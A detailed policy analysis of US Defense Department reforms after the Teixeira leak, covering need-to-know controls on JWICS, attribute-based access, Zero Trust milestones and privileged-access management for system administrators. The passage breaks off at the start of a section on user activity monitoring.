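Beginning on 7 September 2023, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. Penalties ranged from removal from a post to non-judicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a court-martial. The wing commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command. Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action over the unit's culture and its compliance with policy. The Guard also permanently removed two commanders it had suspended in April, the leaders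 of Teixeira's squadron and of the detachment responsible for administrative support to members on federal service.

The penalties gave other commanders a strong reason to inspect their units and report what they found. But they may make junior supervisors less likely to report problems. Some supervisors at Otis had kept quiet because they feared that security officials would overreact.

In December the Air Force announced that it had "implemented several reforms". It listed better enforcement of need to know for electronic and paper documents, more guidance on layered physical security, and clearer duties for individuals and commanders to report worrying behaviour. Security offices would formally hand over and receive a person's record when that person changed assignments. The Air Force also listed training and "cyber hygiene", a loose term for routine precautions such as updating software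 and protecting passwords.

The handover of records is the most specific of these reforms, and it could help with administrators' old accounts, which are easy to forget after a transfer. The statement did not explain how the service would enforce need to know for electronic documents, whether through new software or new instructions. It also described corrective actions as still in progress among airmen, so "implemented" probably meant that some of the reforms had begun. Defense One's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) presented the list alongside the Inspector General's finding that IT specialists do not need intelligence content to maintain a system. None of the announced reforms applied that finding specifically to administrators.

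Daniel Costa, who works on insider threats at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the problem was people, not technology. The Air Force's list largely follows that view. But even if people had been more willing to report Teixeira, security officers would still have had no way to check what he had viewed.

### Evidence of completion

The Pentagon and the Air Force certainly took some of these steps. The 45-day review ended in a signed memo, the Air Force held its stand-down and surveyed its people about security, and the 15 disciplinary cases went ahead. The department has said publicly that it was carrying out the rest, but whether it finished is mostly a matter of inference. There is no known public count of the people who lost SCI approval, the privileged accounts that system owners removed or the control officers that components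 appointed.

According to the Department of War's list, the manual on personnel security and the three volumes on the security of SCI, which cover people, facilities and information systems, last changed in 2020. The department changed the volume on protecting classified information in January 2025 and, on the same day, reissued its manual for special access programmes, which cover its most tightly held projects. An unchanged manual does not prove that nothing happened, because components could revalidate SCI access or register a facility under the old rules. But it suggests that the lasting parts of Austin's memo, if they are in force, rest on separate instructions.

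Auditors had reason to be cautious about such promises even before the memo. In January 2023, the department's Inspector General counted 478 open cybersecurity recommendations, some from 2012, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Has Unimplemented Cyber Recommendations from 2012* (2023).

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of DoD OIG-Issued Reports Related to Protecting Classified Information* (2023), published in July, gives the count most directly relevant to classified information. Over ten years, the office had published 31 audits, 22 evaluations and two special reports on the subject, which made 690 recommendations. In May 2023, 185 of these, or about 27 per cent, were still open. This count and the previous one cover different sets of reports and may overlap, so they should not be added together.

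The 185 recommendations reflect where the department stood before Austin signed the June memo, so they can't be used to judge how well it carried the memo out. The share is also hard to interpret, because some recommendations may have been only months old while others may have waited for years. The full report might sort them by age and subject, but it is classified, so the public can't tell how many concerned administrators. No later public figure for the same set is known.

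Later audits have mostly covered other subjects. In March 2025, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an assessment of the department's policies on sharing sensitive and classified information through non-government networks and apps, a practice Austin had told staff to avoid two years earlier. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) responded in December with a review of information security policy and a summary of seven of its reports since 2021, but this was not a check on whether the 2023 orders were carried out.

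The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the risks from publicly available data about the Defense Department and its people and made 12 recommendations. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must do better to safeguard public information, GAO warns* reported that one group of recommendations called for the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to carry out "required assessments" in areas that included insider threat. GAO probably recommended assessments that were already required because some had not been done. The department agreed with 11 of the recommendations and partly agreed with the other.

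The phased plan for access to classified data is the hardest to trace. According to MeriTalk, the department later issued a policy on managing access to its information systems. The policy assigns the chief information officer to streamline access procedures and gives the chief data and AI officer a part in "dynamic access", in which a system can reassess a person's permissions as circumstances change. The policy partly overlaps with Austin's plan, but it is unclear whether it grew out of that plan.

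## How does a top-secret network decide who needs to know?

Austin wanted people on JWICS to reach only the information they needed to know. A computer can look up a person's clearance, but someone has to specify that person's current task and which reports are relevant to it. JWICS sites that restricted their pages relied on someone at another location to approve written requests.

### From log-in to web page

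A witness in the longer version of the Air Force Inspector General's investigation described the process for getting into a restricted site:

1. The airman logs in to JWICS.
2. A digital certificate proves the airman's identity.
3. The airman asks for access in the Joint Entitlement Management System (JEMS).
4. The airman types a justification.
5. Someone elsewhere validates the request.
6. The website makes its own check before it shows the page.

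The witness's knowledge was some years old, so the details may have changed by the time Teixeira was searching for reports.

Only the justification and its validation address whether an airman needs to know the information. The log-in and the certificate establish who the airman is, and the website can only act on what someone has already approved. The witness complained that the validator was far away and covered about 7,000 airmen. If each made one request a year, the validator would have to judge about 28 every working day, mostly from strangers.

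A technician might truthfully type, "I maintain workstations for an intelligence squadron." That explains why the technician is on the network, but not why they should read a report. A distant validator may not notice the difference. A local supervisor knows the job better, but the supervisors at Otis had invited technicians to intelligence briefings.

An approval can also remain in place after the reason for it has ended. If the airman moves to other work, the website will still treat the approval as valid unless someone withdraws it.

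None of this applies to a site that requires only a log-in. The public evidence does not show how many of the pages Teixeira read were open in this way. The number matters for the remedy because a more careful validator would not have kept him from pages that required no approval.

### Attributes and tags

Attribute-based access control makes a new decision each time someone requests access. Under the definition from NIST, the federal standards institute, the system checks facts about the person, the information and the proposed action, and sometimes conditions such as time or place, against a policy. NIST wrote its guidance for systems outside national security, so its terms are useful for describing JWICS, but the guidance isn't binding there.

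Tags record the facts about each piece of information. The *ISA Access Control Specification* (2023), from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out common tags for information and matching attributes for people and systems, so that computers can decide automatically what to release. Its original purpose was to help federal cyber centres share information. The same tags can give another agency's analyst access to a report while denying it to a technician down the corridor.

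A simple policy for a top-secret report might allow reading only if all three of these conditions hold:

- the reader's clearance is at least as high as the report's classification;
- the reader has every SCI approval the report requires;
- the reader's current assignment matches one of the missions on the report's tag.

The third condition is a proxy for need to know. Without it, the system would let any cleared person with an account read anything, which matches the belief at Otis about what such a person could do.

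The department has had the technology to make this decision for at least a decade. The Department of Defense's *OS ABAC* describes an earlier service, due to close in September 2016, that had four parts. One supplied attributes, another supplied policies, a "decision point" compared them, and an "enforcement point" allowed or blocked the request.

Supplying accurate data is harder. Personnel databases hold clearances, but a person's assignment can change within a week, and someone has to tag each report. A broad tag such as "intelligence support" would admit almost everyone at Otis, while a narrow one could exclude an analyst whose work has just moved to a neighbouring country. Old reports may have no mission tag, so the system must either admit everyone or refuse everyone until somebody tags them. Donald Cook, an official quoted in a Federal News Network item on Transportation Command, said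 the command needed "granular attributes" that he was not sure the department was "really postured to handle".

The Department of War's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026), which covers identity, credential and access management, has a partial answer. Where central records lack the necessary detail, a local workflow can create an attribute, such as a mission assignment or membership of a managed group. Each attribute needs an owner, a review schedule and an event that ends it. For example, a supervisor could assign an analyst to a project for three months, after which every site that checked the attribute would stop admitting the analyst.

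### One technician and one report

Suppose an intelligence unit publishes a report on another country's submarines. Its tag marks it as top secret, requires one SCI approval and limits readers to people assigned to submarine analysis. A technician at the base has the clearance and the approval but is assigned to server maintenance.

The technician tries to open the report's page from an ordinary account. The web portal sends the request to the decision point, which determines that the first two conditions hold but the third does not. The portal blocks access to the page and records the attempt.

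Later the portal develops a storage fault, and the same technician logs in to the storage server with a privileged account. The server's operating system checks whether this account may read the disk, but it does not check the technician's assignment or the report's tag, because those checks are part of the portal. The technician can copy the file and open it elsewhere, even though the portal correctly refused access.

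Encryption and separated duties change the result to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Can the storage technician read the report? | Who else could get round the tag? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the portal checks tags | Yes, by copying the file | Administrators of the portal or the attributes |
| The server encrypts its whole disk and unlocks it at start-up | Yes, while the server is running | The same people |
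| Each file has its own key, and a separate service checks the reader before releasing it | No, the copied file is unreadable | Administrators of the portal, the keys or the attributes |
| The same, with different people running storage, portal, keys and attributes | No, unless a colleague helps | The portal's administrator, when a reader opens the report; others may need a partner |

Encrypting files with separate keys protects far more than whole-disk encryption, provided the technician cannot also obtain the keys. But if the portal decrypts reports for its users, its administrator could still capture a report when an authorised analyst opens it. Decrypting reports on the analyst's computer would instead expose them to whoever maintains that computer.

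An administrator who maintains the attributes could add "submarine analysis" to their own record. The portal would then admit their ordinary account, and the reading would look proper in its log. The people who maintain the attributes should therefore not be able to approve their own changes or erase the record of them.

The Department of War's guide treats administrator roles, and any access that can alter identity, audit or security controls, as higher risk. It also warns of "toxic combinations", in which one person's separate rights are dangerous together. Administrators must regularly compare the accounts on a system with the authorised ones, and investigate any administrator account created by hand. These checks could expose a hidden account, but not someone using an authorised account to copy data.

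### Whose decision is it?

The older definition of need to know, from the 1995 executive order, leaves the decision to whoever shares the information. For a web page, that is in effect the organisation that publishes it. If that organisation lets in anyone with a JWICS log-in, a reader of the page can argue that the organisation has already decided that every user needs to know.

The Air Force investigators wanted users as well as publishers to have a duty to uphold need-to-know, like the one that readers of SCI already had under the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012). A technician who read an open page out of curiosity would then be breaking the rule, even if the publisher had not restricted access to it.

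The difference is even greater for privileged accounts. When an administrator copies a report from a disk, nobody shares it, so a definition of need to know that focuses on the sharer barely applies, while a duty on the user clearly does.

A duty to avoid unneeded reading would also help supervisors, who could treat such reading as a security violation without first suspecting a leak. But the duty would not prevent anyone from reading, and Teixeira kept reading after direct orders to stop. It would also be harder for analysts to follow than for technicians repairing servers, because analysts often cannot tell whether a report is essential until they have read it.

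The user's duty was not a response to the leak. By July 2026, the department had not added the investigators' wider version of that duty to the SCI manual.

Under its general information security manual, the Department of Defense must follow the Director of National Intelligence's policies on sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The manual's January 2025 edition still cites the director's 2013 directive on protecting SCI. This is weak evidence that the basic policy has stayed the same, since lists of references often go out of date. No known public revision extends the user's duty to all the intelligence agencies.

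In December 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took over due process and appeals in SCI cases, according to *DCSA to Handle DOD Security Review Process* (Smith, 2024). This change affects whether a person is eligible for SCI, not which reports the person needs.

### New equipment and old access questions

DIA was modernising JWICS before Teixeira's leak became public. Federal Times' *DIA awards contract to modernize secretive IT network to unnamed firm* (2022) said the work was meant to replace outdated infrastructure, improve cybersecurity and meet users' long-term needs. DIA also wanted to make the network more mobile through secure satellite links. In 2022, Cossa, DIA's chief information officer, put the number of users at more than 200,000, but a year later he said it was a million. He may have been counting different things, but in either case an attribute system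 would need current facts about every user.

The project remained Cossa's first priority in December 2023, Breaking Defense reported. He later said the agency was "almost done" with the technology refresh, according to Defense Daily's *JWICS Tech Refresh Almost Complete, DIA Official Says*. New equipment may make better access checks possible, but people still have to decide who should read what. In DefenseScoop's *Defense Intelligence Agency confronts data access challenges*, Cossa described identity management and data access as unresolved problems in moving intelligence work to the cloud.

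The DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of DIA's Modernization of the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System* (2023) examined whether the modernisation plan met present and future security requirements, but the results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how well the modernisation dealt with security. The auditors reported them on 15 June 2023, two months after the arrest, but the project number dates from 2022, so the leak probably did not prompt the audit.

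The agency was still looking for basic parts of an identity system in 2026. In August its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, said it needed help with areas including "mature zero trust implementation" and JWICS enhancements, according to Jamison (2026) in *DIA, SOCOM Leaders Call for Faster Intel, Secure Networks*. The following month DIA asked companies how they would run and modernise identity and access management across its classified and unclassified networks. *DIA Seeks Industry Input on Enterprise ICAM Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the work would include privileged access controls and that any contract would depend on funding for fiscal years 2027 to 2031.

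DIA wants a contractor to provide this as a managed service around the clock, with most of the staff at the contractor's sites. Some of them would presumably administer the directory that other systems use to identify users. Contractors would then be among the people best able to change a user's attributes, which makes it more important to separate duties.

The clearest change across the wider department is in how people apply for accounts. The department had issued its access policy by September 2024, according to Edwards's *DOD Establishes Policy to Manage Access to IT Systems* (2024), and the chief information officer followed with a memorandum in December 2025. Two months later, the Department of War's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026) announced that the paper access form, DD Form 2875, was being retired as part of the move to Zero Trust.

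Under the Department of War's August 2026 guide, the new process first looks up a person's clearance, citizenship, training and current post, and stops the request at once if a mandatory item is missing. A request for low-risk access can then go through automatically. A request that needs human judgement goes to the supervisor, who attests to the need to know, and to the owner of the system or data. A security manager reviews it only after the supervisor has attested.

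This would place the judgement with someone closer to the person's work than the JEMS validator was. But the supervisor approves access to a system or a role in it, which may cover thousands of reports. The guide also allows manual need-to-know checks only as an interim measure where automatic checks are not feasible. According to the guide, most systems are expected to start with checks based on a person's role and move to attribute-based control as tagging improves.

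Job changes are another weak point. The guide requires components to disable accounts within 24 hours of official notice that someone has left the department. A transfer within the department may at first only prompt someone to review the account, so a technician who moves to another squadron could keep old access longer than one who resigns.

The department aimed to have half of the systems covered by the guide using automated workflows by the end of June 2026 and the rest by September 2027, but there is no known public count of the systems that met the first deadline. The guide leaves policy on classified access to the Director of National Intelligence and the interagency Committee on National Security Systems, so these dates do not show when JWICS sites will change. In November 2026, DISA was still seeking a company to build a prototype identity system for the department (Mitchell, 2026,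 *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA called it the "critical first layer" of the Zero Trust design.

### Sharing after 11 September 2001

Open pages on JWICS are partly deliberate. The 9/11 Commission argued in 2004 that need to know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Investigators cannot request a report they do not know exists. CIA officers learned in early 2000 that a future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not begin looking for him until late August 2001.

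Defence officials have made a similar argument, citing military operations. The Department of Defense's *Identity Access Mgmt*, a page archived in 2016, warned that delays in granting access hampered the "timely sharing of critical information". Cossa told the 2023 conference covered by Breaking Defense that the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza had depended on sharing intelligence with international partners. The department's security manual lists promoting information sharing as a policy, directly after protecting information.

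Officials have continued to push for more sharing since the leak. At the August 2026 conference that Jamison described, Cossa's successor, Edacheril Mathew, wanted a data environment that would bring sensitive information together so that people could find and combine it. The head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, called for more sharing with other agencies and allies. Bringing reports together may help an analyst see a connection, but it also lets the administrators of the shared storage copy more.

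The argument for restricting access is the damage one reader can do. Tighter rules would have reduced how much Manning and Teixeira could each access. But confining every analyst to assigned subjects could recreate the problem the commission described.

One compromise is to let a search show an analyst that a report exists and who owns it, but not the text, which the analyst can then request. The Director of National Intelligence adopted this distinction between discovering and retrieving information in a 2009 directive. The compromise works less well when the title reveals the secret or the owner takes a week to reply.

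The argument for sharing is much weaker for maintenance staff. The commission wanted investigators and analysts to find connections, which is not a technician's job. Sites could block accounts whose only current assignment is maintenance from opening intelligence pages. This requires a reliable record of each person's job but not a detailed mission tag on every report, so the department could do it in the role-based stage of its plan.

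To apply such a rule, the owners of open sites would have to add a check where they now accept any log-in. Some legitimate readers from other agencies could then lose access along with the technicians if their agencies' records of jobs and assignments are incomplete.

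## What do the Zero Trust goals require of privileged accounts?

The Defense Department finished its Zero Trust strategy on 21 October 2022, almost six months before the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, so the strategy was not a response to his leak. Zero Trust is a security design that checks each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network. To carry out the strategy, the department gave its components a list of activities, several of which would change how administrators obtain their rights and how long they keep them.

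The government had been moving toward Zero Trust for more than a year. President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, and Congress included Zero Trust requirements in the defence authorisation act enacted that December. The department opened an office to manage the work in January 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022). Teixeira began posting secrets at about the same time. The law applies to the National Guard as well as the larger services, and the bureau that oversees the Guard received DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025).

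The department was chiefly worried about foreign hackers. Its strategy named China and described intruders who get past the outer defences and then "roam freely" inside. Lopez (2022), in *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture*, listed the containment of such intruders as one of the aims, along with safer sharing of data with partners. The strategy also mentioned threats from inside the department, but many of its methods work better against outsiders. For example, requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen administrator password much less useful to a hacker, who could otherwise do whatever the administrator can. It doesn't stop a dishonest administrator, who can supply both proofs. The useful controls against that person limit what an administrator can do and for how long.

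Under the NIST definition that the department adopted, nobody earns trust solely by being in a particular place or using a government-owned computer. Being on the operations floor at Otis, for example, would not be enough to open anything.

### The activities on the list

The Department of Defense's latest published list of Zero Trust activities revises one from January 2023 and has two stages, a target level and an advanced level. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* placed 91 of the 152 activities in the target level, which leaves 61 for the advanced level.

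Much of the work on administrators involves privileged access management (PAM) tools, which hold administrators' credentials, grant their use and record it. These tools can limit administrator rights to the duration of a task (just-in-time access) and to what the task requires (just-enough access). Seven activities apply most directly to privileged accounts.

| Activity | Level | What a component must do |
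|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Inventory User | Target | Identify its privileged users and the applications that keep their own accounts |
| 1.2.2 Rule Based Dynamic Access, part 1 | Target | Use just-in-time and just-enough access for administrators in "all possible applications" |
| 1.4.1 Migrate Privileged Users, part 1 | Target | Install PAM tools and move the applications that work with them easily |
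| 1.4.2 Migrate Privileged Users, part 2 | Target | Move the more difficult applications and manage exceptions |
| 1.7.1 Deny User by Default | Target | Review privileged users and remove access they do not need |
| 1.4.3 Real-time Approvals, part 1 | Advanced | Automate the approval and refusal of requests |
| 1.4.4 Real-time Approvals, part 2 | Advanced | Use analysis of people's behaviour in those decisions |

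The inventory comes first because a component cannot control an account it does not know about, as the NSA found in 2013. The inventory must also cover applications that keep their own accounts. A database, for example, may have an administrator account that does not appear in the central directory, so that account can stay open after someone disables a departing technician's main log-in. NSA's *User Pillar*, a set of optional recommendations, begins by recommending that a component list every system it has that checks log-ins.

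Components may manage these identities by hand at first, but they must connect the inventory to a process for people who join, move, leave or return. This could help components find an old account that a technician still has after transferring to another squadron.

Under activity 1.4.1, a component buys a PAM tool, identifies which applications and devices work with it, and moves the easy ones to it. The component also puts their emergency and built-in accounts under the tool's control. These accounts deserve early attention because several administrators may share one password, in which case a log shows which account was used but not who used it.

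The components are responsible for this work, so the department may end up with many different tools. On JWICS, DIA and the Air Force would have to agree on whose tool controls a Guard technician's privileged account.

Activity 1.7.1 is part of a capability called least privileged access, which limits people to the "absolute minimum access" that routine, legitimate tasks require. Sherman's April 2023 order on unneeded privileged accounts had a similar aim, so this part of the response to the leak overlapped with the department's 2022 strategy, which had already adopted least privilege. The activity goes further than the order because it calls for components to reduce the permanent rights of current administrators where possible.

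Routine tasks are a sensible basis for permanent rights, but administrators also deal with unexpected failures. A technician with only the rights needed for routine work would need a quick way to get more during a failure, which is the purpose of just-in-time access.

### Temporary rights by 2027, or later?

The list appears to give two deadlines for just-in-time access. Activity 1.2.2 requires it at the target level, which components must reach by the end of fiscal 2027. Activity 1.4.3 also includes just-in-time access, along with just-enough access, through privileged access management (PAM) tools, but it belongs to the advanced level, which is due by fiscal 2032.

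The two entries are consistent if they differ in how requests are approved. By 2027, administrators would receive temporary rights wherever an application can support them, and a supervisor could still approve each request by hand. At the advanced level, the PAM tool would use information about users and groups to approve or refuse requests automatically. This reading is probably correct, since automation is the main new work in 1.4.3. The second phase of the NSA's guidelines, which is part of the target level, also includes 1.2.2.

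Uneven editing may explain the overlap. The department revised only the target-level entries in the current list and left the advanced ones for later, so 1.4.3 may reflect an older plan in which temporary rights came in the second stage. The revised entries also have flaws. Activity 1.2.1, on permissions for applications, repeats the description of the user inventory word for word. Activity 1.2.2 depends on PAM tools, but the list does not include installing them among the activities that come before it.

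The phrase "all possible applications" leaves more room for delay than the overlap does, because somebody has to decide which applications are possible and the entry sets no minimum share. One component could introduce temporary rights on nearly all its servers and another on a handful, and both could report the activity as complete.

### A request at three in the morning

The technician in the earlier example has to repair an intelligence unit's shared folder because its permission list is damaged and the unit cannot open its files. This time the technician has an ordinary account and no permanent rights over the server. The department's list mentions stored passwords, temporary rights and special workstations but does not prescribe each step. A PAM tool would typically handle the repair as follows.

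The technician signs in with a smart card and requests rights over the server for two hours, citing the unit's repair ticket. Ideally this happens on a computer reserved for administrative work, with no e-mail or web browsing through which a hacker could take it over. Someone who steals the technician's ordinary log-in can no longer change the server directly and would have to make a request too. But a technician could request rights for a bad reason by citing a vaguely worded ticket that would justify many actions, or by causing a small fault to get a genuine ticket.

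Next, a supervisor or an automatic rule has to approve the request. A supervisor who knows the equipment can ask why the job needs two hours or why it involves this server, but may be asleep at three in the morning, or may stop reading requests closely after approving dozens a week. An automatic rule responds immediately and can confirm that the ticket exists and that the technician is on shift, but it cannot easily determine whether the repair requires the rights requested. With the advanced level's behaviour analysis, the tool might also refuse a technician who suddenly requested ten times the usual number of servers, but it would not stop a patient technician who stayed within the usual pattern.

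The tool keeps the server's administrator password in an encrypted vault and opens the connection without showing the password to the technician, who therefore can't write it down, lend it to a colleague or reuse it later. The vault doesn't block other ways into the server, such as a forgotten second administrator account, a key file on another machine or physical access to the disk. Whoever runs the vault may also be able to use every password it holds, so a component has to protect that person's account more carefully than any other.

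Just-enough access then limits what the technician can do while connected. For this repair, the component could allow commands that display and fix the permission list but block commands that open or copy files. The technician could not copy the whole disk, but could still add their own ordinary account to the list and read the unit's files through that account.

A narrower design would let the technician only restore the last approved version of the list. That closes the gap for this repair, but an engineer has to work out such a limit in advance for each kind of job. If the last approved version is also damaged, the design fails and someone will need broader rights to fix the folder.

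The PAM tool can record the commands the technician types or everything on the screen. A technician who knows this may hesitate to misuse the session, and would find it hard to deny a change afterwards. The recording does not block misuse, and somebody has to watch or search it. It also covers only the session, so if the technician adds a name to the list and reads the files from an ordinary account the next day, the recording will show the added name but not the reading.

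After two hours the tool closes the connection, withdraws the rights and changes the server's password. Technicians who once collected rights over dozens of machines would start each shift with almost none, so a hacker who took over one of their accounts at a random moment would gain little. Anything a technician added during the session, such as a name on the permission list, a new account or a copied file, remains after the rights expire unless someone compares the server with its earlier state and removes it.

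### Systems that cannot use the tools

Some applications do not work with PAM tools. They may be too old, or their manufacturer may have built in a single administrator password that no outside tool can manage. Activity 1.4.2 allows risk-based exceptions for these applications, with the goal of eventually replacing or retiring the applications themselves. The entry gives no date for this other than the target-level deadline.

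The activity's stated outcome is that privileged activities have moved to the tool and that "access is fully managed". A list of exceptions is hard to reconcile with that outcome unless the department considers approved exceptions managed. If it does, a component could complete the activity while some administrators keep permanent passwords.

Components can reduce the risk by keeping such a password in a sealed envelope, requiring two people to open it, and changing the password after each use. This would suit a system that needs attention twice a year, but staff who had to do it every night would soon find it a nuisance and be tempted to memorize the password.

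Even a well-run PAM tool needs one exception of this kind, an emergency account outside the vault. If the tool fails, administrators need another way to reach the servers, including the one that runs the tool. But a dishonest administrator could target that account.

Software accounts are another difficulty. A backup program, for example, logs in by itself every night. Nobody can approve each log-in, and just-in-time access has little effect on a program that always has a task. Activity 1.7.1 requires components to remove excess permissions from such accounts, and activity 2.1.3 requires them to enter each account in a central identity system, approve an exception for it or mark it for retirement. But a backup program needs permission to read files, so components would leave that permission in place, and an administrator could still reach the files through the program.

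There may soon be many more privileged software accounts. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the director of DISA, wants to automate network configuration changes and use AI agents to defend networks (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). An agent that reconfigures a firewall needs a privileged account, and people will administer the agent.

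### Activities that affect ordinary reading

PAM tools would have made little difference to Teixeira's searches, because he appears to have read intelligence through an ordinary account. But two of the target-level activities in the table also apply to ordinary accounts, and these are more relevant to what went wrong at Otis.

Under activity 1.2.2, applications limit access to their functions and data based on attributes of the user, the device and the environment. Activity 1.7.1 requires applications to deny access by default to data restricted to users with a specific role or attribute. If applied to an intelligence site on JWICS, these measures could have denied access to a technician whose recorded job was maintenance.

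Access controls based on roles or attributes would work only where someone had decided that a page needed them. Activity 1.7.1 requires components to identify such data, but a publisher who considers a report suitable for every JWICS user could leave it open and still comply. The department would have to decide, based on need to know, whether every JWICS user should be able to open such a report.

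The list also covers the data itself. Its data access control capability is meant to provide security strong enough to separate groups of readers within the same classification, which is the technical side of need to know. Another capability covers encryption and digital rights management. If someone else holds the keys, these may hinder an administrator who can get at the disk more than a PAM tool would.

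### Deadlines and progress

The Department of Defense's *ZT Execution Roadmap* set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, for reaching the target level. The current list keeps that date as mandatory but describes the durations beside individual activities as notional.

By February 2025 the department had completed 14 per cent of its target-level activities. There appears to be no newer public figure. The strategy was then 28 months old, so progress had averaged half a percentage point a month. To finish the other 86 per cent in the remaining 31 months, components would have had to work more than five times as fast.

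That comparison is probably too harsh, because components spend the early years planning and buying, and one new tool can complete several activities when they switch it on. But the percentage combines very different kinds of work, from counting devices to dividing up networks, so it does not show whether any component had moved its administrators to a PAM tool.

Harper reported that the 2027 deadline still stood in November 2026. Stanton told a conference that month that configuring a Zero Trust network's firewalls and access rules was "non-trivial", and that giving such a system to a combatant command without training would not work. DISA is developing the training at the same time as the technology.

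His warning matters for privileged accounts because the staff who configure access rules are administrators too. If one of them makes a mistake or a malicious change, it could let people in across a whole network. A component that gives its server technicians temporary rights but lets the staff who write the rules keep permanent ones has moved the risk to a smaller group.

Intruders reportedly breached Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud platform, which handles personnel data, pay, logistics and maintenance. The Air Force built the platform on Zero Trust principles. One source said the intruders exploited a software flaw to reach its control plane, the layer from which administrators create and configure everything else on the platform (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). Contractors reportedly discovered the intrusion while patching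 a vulnerability. The department has not confirmed it, and an official in the chief information officer's organisation declined to discuss it.

If the source is right, the intruders used a software flaw to reach an area with administrator privileges. A PAM tool checks people who request privileges through it, so it may never check someone who gets in through a flaw in the underlying system. Such a flaw could help a dishonest insider as well as a foreign hacker, though Cloud One provides no evidence of that.

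John Kindervag, who devised the Zero Trust model, told Bernstein that too many people treat it as a checklist when it is a strategy. He also said, though not specifically about Cloud One, that when a Zero Trust system fails, it is because a policy failed somewhere in the process. If every failure is attributed to policy, it is hard to see what breach could count against the model. His complaint about checklists is more useful, because the department measures progress by counting completed activities. For administrators, a better measure would be how many still hold permanent rights and how many systems those rights cover.

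### The new strategy and the expiring memorandum

The department has been writing a second version of the strategy. In September 2025, Randy Resnick of its Zero Trust office expected to release it by December or January, MeriTalk reported. By December, he estimated March 2026, DefenseScoop reported. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the department has published it.

Resnick described the document as a "global update" that would extend the programme beyond information technology, including to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power and water systems. The document might also clear up the confusion over just-in-time access. The department plans to revise the advanced-level activities in the next edition of its list, but it could do that without a new strategy.

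The main policy document for carrying out the 2022 strategy may have lapsed. The department issued Directive-Type Memorandum 25-003, "Implementing the DoD Zero Trust Strategy", on 17 July 2025 and amended it that September. Such memorandums are temporary, but the department can extend them or replace them with permanent instructions. The Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, a list with entries up to May 2026, gives its expiry date as 17 July 2026.

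No replacement is known. The Department of War's *DoW Instructions*, which has entries as late as September 2026, contains no instruction on Zero Trust. An extension is quite possible, because the department often extends these memoranda. One from 2013 was still on the list in 2026 after six changes. The chief information officer's memorandum on cloud security, from February 2024, now runs until February 2028.

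A lapse would have a limited effect. The deadline is still in the list of activities, and the military services were still working towards it four months after the expiry date. The department's permanent instruction on access management, issued in September 2024, also remains in force. But a component that had fallen behind could more easily put off an expensive PAM project if no current policy document required it.

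### Coverage of the top-secret network

The Zero Trust programme covers the whole department, but its documents deal more directly with the two lower networks, NIPRNet and SIPRNet. The 2022 strategy named them as examples of the networks it was meant to cover, and the 2025 memorandum gave them priority. JWICS's place in the programme is less certain.

The reason is partly legal. JWICS is a national security system, a category that includes systems used for intelligence or classified information. A 1990 presidential directive makes the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of these systems. The strategy and the current list both preserve that authority, specifying that the national manager, "rather than the DoD", sets Zero Trust guidance for them. SIPRNet belongs to the same category because it carries secret information, but it is also a stated priority.

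JWICS is not exempt, because the strategy applies to components that own national security systems, and DIA is one of them. The department noted in 2022 that the national manager for these systems had sent out numerous memoranda directing all of them to move to Zero Trust. So before the leak, DIA already had instructions to start, though the department's list does not by itself determine what DIA's administrators must do or when.

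The NSA's public guidance follows the department's framework closely. NSA's *ZIG Discovery Phase* (2026) is meant for national security systems as well as for the department and its contractors. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges all 152 activities in five phases, starting with a "discovery" phase in which an organisation finds out what it has. The first three phases make up the target level. The agency published the guidelines for the second and third on 30 January 2026, about 20 months before the department's deadline (NSA, 2026).

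The guidelines show DIA how to introduce PAM tools on JWICS, using the same activities that apply to SIPRNet. They do not require DIA to do so, because the NSA presents the tasks as recommendations that each organisation should adapt. Automated approval of administrators' requests has even less support, because it belongs to the advanced level, for which the NSA has said only that it may write guides later. Any binding schedule for JWICS would have to come from the national manager's orders or from DIA.

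Much of the work seems still to be done. In September 2026, DIA was still asking companies how they would run its identity systems, including the controls on privileged access, so some of those controls could easily arrive after September 2027. Until then, a technician on a Guard base might have to request two hours of administrator rights on a SIPRNet server while keeping permanent rights on a JWICS server in the next room.

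## Who watches the administrators?

Since 2012, federal standards have required agencies to be able to monitor everyone who uses a classified network, including administrators. Administrators are harder to monitor than analysts because they maintain the workstations that run the monitoring software and the servers that store its records. The monitoring system also needs its own administrators. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, who did this kind of work as an IT specialist in DIA's Insider Threat Division.

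### What the software must record

Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSD 504) formally defines user activity monitoring (UAM). The National Insider Threat Task Force explained the directive's 2014 version in *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*. An agency must be able to observe and record what an individual does, at any time, on any device that accesses government information, in order to detect insider threats and support authorised investigations. The directive lists five minimum capabilities, which would apply to a technician repairing a shared folder roughly as follows.

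| Capability | What it captures | Example from the repair |
|---|---|---|
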